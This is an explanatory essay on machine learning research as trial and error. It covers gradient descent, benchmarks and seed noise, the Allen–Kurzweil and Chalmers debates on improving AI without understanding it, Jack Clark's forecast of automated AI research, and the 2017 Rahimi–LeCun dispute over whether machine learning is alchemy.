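# Machine learning research as trial and error, and the charge that it is alchemy

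## How machine learning systems are built and tested

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. Chatbots, translation software and image generators all use it. The field has advanced largely by trial and error. Researchers make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score improves, whether or not anyone can explain why. Two researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, compared this practice to alchemy in 2017. Others predict that if people can improve AI without understanding it, AI systems doing the same research may not need to understand it either. Both the complaint and the prediction depend on what researchers adjust and how they know that a change has helped.

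### Models and training

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and produces other numbers. Its output depends partly on adjustable numbers inside the function, called parameters. In *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) compare a parameter to a knob on a machine. Turning the knob changes how the machine behaves and how well it does its job.

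Take a model that predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the length of the ride by a single parameter, w. Suppose the only ride on record covered 2 kilometres and cost 6 dollars. The model's prediction for that ride is 2w dollars, so its error is 2w − 6. A loss function condenses such errors into one number that is low when the predictions are good. A common choice is to square the error:

L(w) = (2w − 6)²

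If w starts at 0, the predicted fare is 0 and the loss is 36. The gradient is the slope of the loss, the rate at which it changes as w changes. Calculus gives it here as 8w − 24, which comes to −24 when w is 0. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent is the procedure of moving the parameter a little way down the slope, working out the new slope, and moving again:

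new w = old w − (step size × gradient)

With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes w from 0 to 1.2. The later ones run as follows.

| Steps taken | w | Predicted fare | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.40 | 12.96 | −14.4 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 | −8.64 |
| 3 | 2.352 | 4.70 | 1.68 | −5.18 |
| 10 | 2.982 | 5.96 | 0.001 | −0.15 |

The steps get shorter because the slope flattens out near the bottom. In this example, the best w is clearly 3 even without gradient descent, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that an exact solution exists only in special cases, such as when the loss is quadratic in the parameters, as it is here. For almost everything else, researchers have to reduce the loss step by step. Serrano and colleagues compare this to a hiker in a mountain range at night, who feels for the steepest way down,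 takes a small step and feels again.

Modern models are mostly neural networks, functions built from layers of simple connected units. Most of their parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, and each training step slightly adjusts all or most of them at once, usually using a small random batch of the data (a method called stochastic gradient descent). Nobody specifies what the layers should respond to. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a very long list of numbers, and Serrano and colleagues observe that people generally cannot explain how the arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

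### What training leaves to the researcher

Gradient descent found the value of w, but a person decided to multiply distance by a single number, when a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre might have worked better. That was a decision about the model's architecture, which is the set of parameters it has and how they combine to turn an input into an output. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most to each prediction. Someone building a transformer still has to choose the number of layers, their width, and many other details.

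The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest is plain gradient descent. Adam, long a standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to adjust the step size for each parameter separately.

Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training starts, such as the step size (or learning rate). The step size matters a great deal even for the taxi model. A step size of 0.125 takes w from 0 to exactly 3 in one move. A step size of 0.3 takes it past 3 to 7.2, where the loss is about 71, then back to −2.88, where the loss is about 138, and each later move ends farther from 3. Small enough steps always lower the training loss, but steps that are too small waste computing time, and the right size differs from one model to the next. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model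 performance*, and *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) also count the choice of optimizer and the number of layers as hyperparameters. Treating the optimizer, the number of layers and settings like the step size as separate categories makes it easier to say what an experiment changed.

Training does not set the step size, the number of layers or the optimizer. It relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in a parameter of a function that is already in place. The step size does not appear in L(w), so the loss has no slope with respect to it. The number of layers has no slope either, because a network can have 16 layers or 17 but nothing in between. The optimizer is the procedure that uses the gradient to change the parameters. Researchers therefore make these choices by training a model one way, training it again another way, and comparing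 the results. Some methods automate parts of this search, but they too work mostly by running the training many times.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) illustrates how many such choices there are. It describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, trained a language model called SmolLM3. The team's standard test model had about a billion parameters in 16 layers. The optimizer was a variant of Adam, with three further settings of its own. The step size rose to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps and later fell to a tenth of that. The team derived few of these values from first principles. It took the architecture from Meta's Llama 3.2 model because years of other people's experiments had already gone into that design.

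Most of the examples from here on involve language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text that comes before it. After training on enormous amounts of text, and further training on examples and feedback, a language model can answer questions, translate and write computer code. An AI agent combines a language model with additional software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. An agent working on machine learning can edit a training program, run it, read the score and try something else.

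### Tests, benchmarks and chance

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. The taxi model fits its one ride perfectly and may still be badly wrong about a trip to the airport, and a model with billions of parameters can memorise many of its examples. Researchers therefore set some data aside, train without it, and measure performance on it afterwards. Serrano and colleagues compare this held-out test to an exam. A student who saw the questions in advance may score well, but the teacher learns nothing from the mark. They say test data must not be used for any purpose before the final test. Someone who tries twenty step sizes and picks the one with the best test score has used the test to build the model, so careful researchers reserve a separate portion, the validation data, for such choices.

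A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, which many groups use to compare their methods. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the recipe as dividing the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and letting builders compete to have their models rank highest on the test set. MMLU, an often-cited benchmark for language models, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Benchmarks are needed alongside the loss because a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more capable. Hugging Face gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which will show a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to predict.

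Benchmark scores also vary by chance. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed, so a different seed produces a different model.

Fixing the seed does not always solve the problem. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, 10,000 + 1 rounds back to 10,000, and subtracting 10,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports calculations that came out differently from run to run on the same system with the same seeds. Training can amplify such small differences. *Reproducible by Seed?*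 (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its benchmark score by a few percentage points. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models of a billion parameters on 25 datasets, three times on each with new seeds. For some datasets, the standard deviation between repeat runs, a measure of their typical spread, was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports swings of 2–4% for models of about that size and warns that a 2% gain on a benchmark is often just luck. A benchmark with few questions adds sampling error, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that error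 was 3.4 points either way for a test of 1,000 questions, and the variation from retraining with new seeds was roughly twice as large.

Average scores over several benchmarks vary less between runs than scores on a single benchmark. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three runs that differed by as much as 1.7 points on a single benchmark but by only 0.2 points on the average of ten. The three runs shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably have differed more. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fully separate runs, ten at each of five model sizes, all under half a billion parameters. Accuracy was largely consistent except in two runs. But models that differed only in their seed often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance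 and 1 is perfect agreement, so models with similar scores can behave quite differently.

The obvious remedy is to repeat every experiment several times, but hardly anyone can afford to do that with large models. Apart from that one check, the *Metadata Conditioning* experiments were also single runs.

### The research loop

Day-to-day research on models repeats a cycle. The team starts with a baseline, a working system to compare changes against. Someone proposes a change, such as a new kind of layer, another optimizer, or a different mix of training text. Trying it on a full-sized model would cost too much, so the team runs a proxy experiment, a small run meant to predict the result of the large one. If the changed version beats the baseline, it becomes the new baseline; otherwise the team drops the idea. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, because after two simultaneous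 changes nobody can tell which made the difference.

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its main proxy was the one-billion-parameter model described above, trained on 45 billion tokens. One such run took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, tested some of its ideas on a model with 3 billion parameters.

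Reasonable ideas often fail. Hugging Face notes that training on a large archive of scientific papers does not produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers contain so much knowledge. The suggested explanation, that papers are too specialised and too uniform in style, came after the result, and the decision to leave them out did not depend on it. Google's guide does advise researchers to spend most of their time gaining insight and comparatively little chasing the lowest error. By insight it means practical knowledge of which hyperparameters affect the error most, which need retuning together and which can be left alone. A team can know all this about a method without knowing why it works.

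The weak point of the loop is the jump in scale. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 datasets using models of 150 million parameters and checked the ranking against models of a billion. For about 80% of the pairs, the dataset that looked better at the small size was also better at the large one. Guessing would have got 50%, so the small models were useful proxies, but they were wrong on about one pair in five even though the larger models had less than seven times as many parameters. Reliability also depends on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that small models predict large ones best on benchmarks where the spread of scores between models is wide compared with the random variation in a single model's score during training.

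Some abilities do not show up in small models. Allen-Zhu gave models with 1.3 billion parameters a two-step puzzle, with three people's birth years followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models could only guess the birth years of the second group. A proxy experiment at that size cannot show which of two architectures would be better at such reasoning, since both score at chance. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reviews cases where proxies did very well. In one, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But the paper also argues that small experiments cannot establish their own reliability, so researchers have to run larger ones to check.

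For this reason, Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that does harm in a small run can be ruled out with confidence, while one that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 of these experiments, which took about 115,000 GPU-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main training run. The team still had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem.

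## The argument that AI can be improved without being understood

The SmolLM3 team built a working model through more than 100 experiments, with no theory that could have predicted most of the results. Whether such research can keep improving AI, and whether machines could take it over, depends partly on how much understanding it requires. People were already arguing about this in 2011, though mostly about understanding brains.

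### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and progress becomes too fast to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it around 2045, based on what he called the law of accelerating returns, by which measures such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of computer chips improve exponentially.

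Allen and Greaves objected that running existing software on faster computers would not make it smarter, so somebody would have to write better software. In a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post from the same month, they wrote that this "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They thought science had barely begun to develop that understanding.

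Allen and Greaves also expected the work to get slower. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake, in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments. Their main example was the brain. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they point out that the closer scientists look at it, the more variation they find in its neurons. Kurzweil expected each discovery to speed up the next, but Allen and Greaves expected each to reveal more to explain. They also thought that major insights arrive irregularly. They concluded that the singularity might happen one day, but not for a very long time.

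The article also considered AI that does not imitate the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that a brain scan would be useless without knowledge of how the parts behave, and that AI research was far from its goal and subject to the same brake. AI Impacts comments that the article gives too little evidence to judge any of this. It has no measurements of progress in brain science or AI, and slow progress can still reach a given goal by a given date.

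### Replies from Cannon and Kurzweil

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied on 13 October that "the Singularity does not require understanding". He argued that if brain scanners keep improving, people will eventually be able to record a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. Allen and Greaves had said that a scan would have to capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, but saw no reason why scanners could not do that too, and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging. That technique tracks blood flow in patches of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, which is far less detail than he needed.

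Cannon's reply also has little to do with trial and error. A photocopier reproduces a text without improving it, and an exact copy of a human brain would be about as intelligent as the original. Today's language models did not come from brain scans either. His argument still supports only the general point that people can sometimes make a thing work before they can explain it.

Kurzweil himself replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book on the subject. He agreed that researchers would need to understand in detail how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, but he thought there was much less to learn than Allen supposed. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he reasoned that the genome holds the brain's design, so the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome. He put the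 amount at tens of millions of bytes, for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. That is more than a million connections per byte, which is only possible if the brain repeats the same patterns many times.

A short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied the game for centuries. But Kurzweil also said that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain, and that the same is true of AI. This fits neural networks well, since programmers write only the training program, which is short compared with the billions of numbers it produces from the data. Kurzweil also remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, which is the part of the exchange closest to this section's argument.

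### Extendible methods

A year earlier, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had argued in *The Singularity* that AI could go beyond the human level if people created it by an extendible method, which he defined as one that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems. Once they had used such a method to create human-level AI, they would soon be able to extend it and produce AI more intelligent than any human.

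Some methods of producing intelligence fail this test. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, Cannon's route, has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought that machine learning and artificial evolution would probably be extendible, since people could improve the algorithm or run the process for longer.

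The definition doesn't require anyone to know why the method works. Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought. Another critic, Igor Aleksander, claimed that designing a superhuman system would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. In a later reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence. He was more cautious about using evolution as evidence, because it took hundreds of millions of years and may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only a few planets, anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it evolves easily.

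A single training run is not an extendible method. In the taxi example, further steps achieve nothing once w reaches 3, and to do better somebody has to change the model or find more data. The whole research loop of trial and error is a better candidate. Researchers have used it to scale neural networks to trillions of parameters, although they needed so many experiments and restarts that the method may not extend "easily".

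The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from human-level AI to something better. For the much larger improvements after that, he relied on the more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He described ordinary extension as hill-climbing, where every step has to lead upwards. That is a fair description of keeping only the changes that raise the score.

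A hill-climber can get stuck. Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark. Change A alone lowers the score to 58 and change B alone lowers it to 59, but together they raise it to 65. A team that tests one change at a time will reject both. Chalmers thought a hill-climber was less likely to get stuck when it has an enormous number of directions to move in, because one of them will probably lead up. He added that designers can also spot a promising area some distance away and go straight there.

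It is less clear that designers can do without understanding when they leap to a distant area, because they need some reason to expect good results there. Otherwise they have to try combinations blindly. Twenty possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so blind search soon becomes a lot of work, though machines may be able to do much more of it than people can.

### General relativity or Lego

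In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of the argument that does not involve brains. In *Automating AI Research*, he writes that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity, which took a radical new idea. Researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some part of it, such as the amount of data, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. The SmolLM3 restart is a small example.

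Clark allowed for exceptions, naming the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each input, as ideas that made AI far more efficient. He did not think AI systems could yet come up with such radical ideas, but he thought that if they could do the routine work, they might still improve themselves, only more slowly. He estimated at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI systems would be able to build their own successors with no human involvement.

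It is hard to say how far this supports research without understanding. Clark does not measure how much of the field's progress came from routine work versus the exceptions. If a few rare ideas account for most of the gains, a process that never produces them could be very slow. Finding out why a large training run has broken down also takes some understanding, if only of the training program and the hardware.

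### The argument in five premises

These replies suggest a general argument, which can be called the argument from success without theory:

1. AI has improved greatly.
2. People achieved this without understanding AI.
3. So improving AI does not require understanding it.
4. Automated researchers, meaning AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little or no human help, can carry out the same process.
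5. The process will keep working as AI systems become more complex.

The conclusion is that automated researchers can go on improving AI without understanding it, and that its growing complexity need not slow them down.

Premises 1 and 2 establish premise 3 only for the improvements people have already made. Medieval masons built cathedrals without a theory of structures, but that doesn't show they could have built a long suspension bridge without one. Premise 5 has to justify the step from past improvements to future ones, and the complexity brake applies most directly to that step. Allen and Greaves would also have rejected premise 3. In one of the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that people cannot create the necessary software at all without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

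Allen and Greaves meant understanding of human cognition, but someone else might mean understanding of a particular trained model, or of the method used to train it. It is possible to understand one of these without understanding the others. The developers of a language model know every step of their training program and may know a good deal about why some of the steps help, even though they cannot explain how the finished model arrives at its answers and have no agreed theory of intelligence. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend for intelligence and for trained models than for training methods. If it is true only of intelligence, then premise 3 shows only that a theory of intelligence is unnecessary, and automated researchers might still need some understanding of the methods they are working on.

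**Needed for any progress, or for fast progress?** Allen and Greaves said that the software was impossible without understanding, and also that it would not arrive by 2045. A single success without theory would refute the first claim but not the second. Suppose one idea in a hundred works when researchers choose blindly, and one in ten works when they have a good theory. Researchers will make progress either way, but without the theory they will need about ten times as many experiments for each success. Clark expects that AI without original ideas would still improve itself, but more slowly. Whether slow progress is good enough depends on what the experiments cost and how many automated researchers can run.

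Whether AI is improved without being understood depends on whose understanding is meant. A field can contain knowledge that no single member has, and an engineer can use a method that somebody else worked out from theory. Automated researchers might also come to understand things about AI that people do not. This would look to people like improvement without understanding, even though the AI systems understood what they were doing. Clark worries that as AI systems contribute more of the ideas behind their own training, people may lack the intuitions and intellectual foundations to see what the changes mean.

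### What evidence would bear on the premises

Benchmark results are the obvious evidence for premise 1. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This leaves little doubt that AI has improved at that kind of programming. But the argument requires improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and Chalmers warned that a gain in one ability does not automatically bring gains in others.

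To test premise 2, someone would have to find out what the inventors of the most important improvements knew before they ran their experiments. A theory that predicted the result would count against the premise, but an explanation found afterwards, such as Hugging Face's account of why scientific papers make poor training data, would not. Rejected ideas matter too, because a theory can be useful just by helping researchers decide what not to try.

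Premise 3 could in principle be tested directly. Two groups of researchers, human or automated, would get the same model, computers and time, but only one would get the best available explanation of how the training method works. If both made equal progress, that explanation was not needed for that task. If the informed group did better, the size of its lead would measure how much understanding speeds up progress.

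Tests of automated researchers bear on premise 4 if the tests cover the whole research loop. Clark notes that one popular task, writing fast low-level code for AI chips, suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result. Success at this task is weaker evidence that AI can do work that requires choosing the question or deciding whether a surprising result is real.

Premise 5 faces an objection that has nothing to do with understanding. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam suggests that the difficulty of designing an intelligent system may grow faster than the intelligence of the designers. He takes the case where difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence of the system. Suppose a human team, whose intelligence counts as 1, builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. If each AI then designs the next one, the rule is:

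intelligence of new AI = 2 × √(intelligence of its designer)

| System | Intelligence | Gain over its designer |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 100% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 41% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 19% |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 9% |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 4% |

The series never passes 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each AI would be twice as intelligent as the one before. Even a perfect theory of AI would remove the limit only if it changed how difficulty grows.

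Naam chose the square by analogy rather than measurement. His calculation also leaves out increases in computing power, time or the number of AI systems working together, all of which could push the series past 4. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion of intelligence, but he doubted that they would set in so early. He argued that among humans, fairly small differences in design ability seem to lead to very large differences in what people design. Records of how much labour and computing power each further gain in AI has taken would help to settle the matter, especially if they covered many years and separated gains due to better methods from those due to bigger machines.

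## The 2017 dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy

A machine learning researcher made the best-known claim that people improve AI without understanding it. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google told the audience at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. The next day Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong, because engineering almost always comes before theory.

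### The award talk

Rahimi was on stage to accept a prize. NeurIPS gave its 2017 test of time award to *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, which he and Ben Recht had published ten years earlier. Kernel machines were then a popular alternative to neural networks. They make predictions by measuring how similar a new example is to the training examples. A common measure of the similarity of two numbers, x and y, is:

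k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2)

This similarity is 1 when the numbers are equal, about 0.61 when they are 1 apart, and close to 0 when they are far apart. Training normally requires the similarity of every example to every other, so 100,000 examples need a table of 10 billion entries.

Rahimi and Recht avoided the table by turning each number into a list of random features. Each feature has the form √2 cos(ωx + b), where ω is a random number drawn from a bell curve and b is a random angle. Multiplying a feature of x by the same feature of y gives cos(ω(x − y)) + cos(ω(x + y) + 2b). Averaged over many features, the first term approaches k(x, y) and the second approaches zero because b is random. A linear model that uses these features can therefore do nearly the same job as a kernel machine, with much less computation.

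The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so an error of about 1% takes around 10,000 features. Yet in most of the experiments a few hundred were enough. Rahimi recalled that he and Recht had worried that the "rigor police" would ask them to explain this. This was his joking name for researchers, such as Nati Srebro and Manfred Warmuth, who asked hard questions at the conference. They were worried enough to find an answer. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) gave conditions under which random features predict well without having to reproduce a kernel accurately, and a limit on the test error based on the amount of data and the number of features.

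Rahimi thought the field had since lost this habit. "Alchemy worked," he said, and he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, though they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. But he objected to what people were now building with such methods. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he pointed to systems that govern health care and mediate civic dialogue, and said he wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". He ended by asking for simple experiments and simple theorems.

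Synced described Rahimi's complaint as the black box problem, that nobody can say why a trained model gives a particular answer. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* was more exact in reporting his complaint that researchers also don't understand the techniques they use to build the models.

One of the talk's own examples turned out to have a simple explanation. A colleague's training had collapsed after another team changed the way TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, rounded numbers. It looked like a case of mysterious fragility. A week later, Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that somebody had found the cause. Adam, the optimizer, keeps a running average of squared gradients:

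new average = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

The new rounding had turned β₂, usually 0.999, into 1. Adam then made no use of new gradients, and parts of its calculation divided by zero. The addendum conceded that this was an ordinary software bug but upheld two other cases, in which changing only the order in which numbers were added led gradient descent to very different solutions.

In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht also explained that by "rigor" they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that experimenting had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, and called for controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain a puzzling system. They did not want the field to slow down. They also restored a line that Rahimi had forgotten to deliver, which praised batch normalization, a widely used and much-debated component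 of neural networks.

### Gradient descent on a badly conditioned problem

Rahimi also included a demonstration in the talk and published its code as *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*. The tiny network multiplies six input numbers by a matrix W₂, then multiplies the result by a matrix W₁ to output ten numbers. The correct answers come from multiplying the same six numbers by a fixed matrix A. A perfect solution exists, since any W₁ and W₂ whose product is A bring the loss to zero.

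The problem is difficult because A is badly conditioned, meaning that it stretches its input far more in some directions than in others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. It was 10²⁰ in the talk, which a colleague thought suspiciously high, but the addendum reports similar behaviour at 10⁵. Rahimi tried plain gradient descent with four step sizes and Adam with another four, for 3,000 steps each. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude and then seemed to level off above zero. More data would not have helped, because minimising the exact average loss gave similar curves.

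A loss with just two parameters, x and y, behaves in much the same way:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 0.001y²)

The slope is x in the x direction and only 0.001y in the y direction. With a step size of 1, each step replaces x with x − x = 0 and y with y − 0.001y = 0.999y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, gradient descent runs as follows.

| Steps taken | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.000499 |
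| 100 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.000409 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.0000676 |
| 4,603 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.00000005 |

The first step reduces x to zero and cuts the loss by 99.9%. y then takes about 4,600 more steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. Anyone watching the loss might think training had finished after the first step.

A larger step size barely helps. In *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes on training dynamics, Grosse shows that the step size has to stay below 2 divided by the steepest curvature, or the parameter in that direction swings farther and farther from the minimum. The limit in this example is 2, and even just below it y needs about 2,300 steps. Because the steep direction limits the step size used in both directions, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, which is 1,000 here.

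Rahimi writes in his notebook that gradient descent hits an "optimization floor", which is probably too strong. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* that two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima, and that at any point where the loss is flat but above its minimum, some direction lowers it. Gradient descent was therefore more likely making slow progress than stuck.

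The notebook also includes a run of the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which calculates at each step how best to change both matrices together. In the two-parameter example, this is equivalent to dividing each slope by its own curvature, which brings both x and y to zero in one step. In the notebook's plot, the method's loss drops below a millionth within 190 steps. However, the code squares the sum of the errors when it should add up their squares. Positive and negative errors can therefore cancel, so the curve is not strictly comparable with the others. The method also needs a lot of computation and memory for large networks. Rahimi's network has only 96 parameters, but for a billion parameters, a full table of how they interact would have a billion billion entries.

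It is unclear how far results from a small linear network apply to the large networks people use. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) found that adding linear layers can make gradient descent significantly faster, even on some simple problems that need only one layer. The addendum suggests that gradient descent does so well in practice partly because researchers adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them. The architectures that survive therefore suit these optimizers, and a better optimizer can give a worse test error on them. A team that changes only the optimizer may get stuck at a local optimum, as in hill climbing, and reject an optimizer that would have done better with a different architecture.

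### LeCun's reply

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, agreed that understanding is good, but wrote that inventing new methods and "new tricks" is another important goal. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. This happens, he wrote, because theorists like simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He compared attacking the field for alchemy to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory.

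LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous. The loss function of a neural network can have many dips, so nobody could guarantee that gradient descent would find a good solution. He wrote that researchers had therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, in favour of methods that came with proofs. Among those methods he included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award. He compared the switch to looking for car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

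LeCun was one of the few who had kept working on neural networks through those years, so he knew the episode well but was hardly neutral. Small datasets and slow computers had also held neural networks back, and he did not try to separate their effects from those of the demand for proofs. Still, the episode is strong evidence against requiring a theoretical guarantee before using a method, because a field that kept to that rule would have abandoned neural networks, its most successful idea.

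The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), thought LeCun had argued against points that Rahimi's talk did not make. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was pedagogy and that "Math for math's sake won't help." He said experts such as LeCun had built their intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but their work looked like magic to newcomers because people talked about entire models instead of small building blocks. He wanted the experts to teach what they knew through simple experiments and theorems, so that others could become as productive. He also agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed researchers up.

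LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always exist. Synced reported that he pointed to the three-body problem. No general formula gives the motion of three objects that attract each other by gravity, but astronomers can use the law of gravity to calculate their orbits step by step, often with great accuracy. Nobody has been able to use the rule for gradient descent to predict with similar accuracy, before training, what a large network will be able to do.

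The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to LeCun's car keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He agreed with LeCun about practical goals, but argued that somebody who wants to understand the terrain has good reason to start where the light is and move outwards. Barak compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon's work and the invention of public-key methods, a period he also likened to alchemy when he taught the subject. Rahimi's small network is a good example of research under the streetlight, because nobody needs to train it but it is simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about.

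By 2019, little of the disagreement over trial and error remained. That February, LeCun spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) meeting, subtitled "Alchemy or Science?". His abstract describes empiricism as "a perfectly legitimate method of investigation, albeit an inefficient one". He wrote that theory would "greatly accelerate progress", but that people should not expect too much practical help from very general theories. So neither LeCun nor Rahimi thought that progress requires full understanding, and both thought understanding would speed it up. Their agreement supports the argument from success without theory only if slower progress is good enough.

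### Steam engines, telescopes and aeroplanes

LeCun's list of inventions also bears on the broader question of whether people must understand a machine to improve it. The dates of the inventions partly support his argument.

| Invention | Early working version | What the builders knew | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thomas Newcomen's pump, 1712 | The atmosphere presses on a vacuum with great force | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824; laws of thermodynamics, about 1850 |
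| Telescope | Dutch spectacle makers, 1608 | How to grind lenses, after three centuries of making spectacles | Johannes Kepler's theory of the telescope, 1611 |
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Lift and drag of small wings, measured in a wind tunnel | Ludwig Prandtl's theories of air flow near a surface, 1904, and of wings, 1918 |

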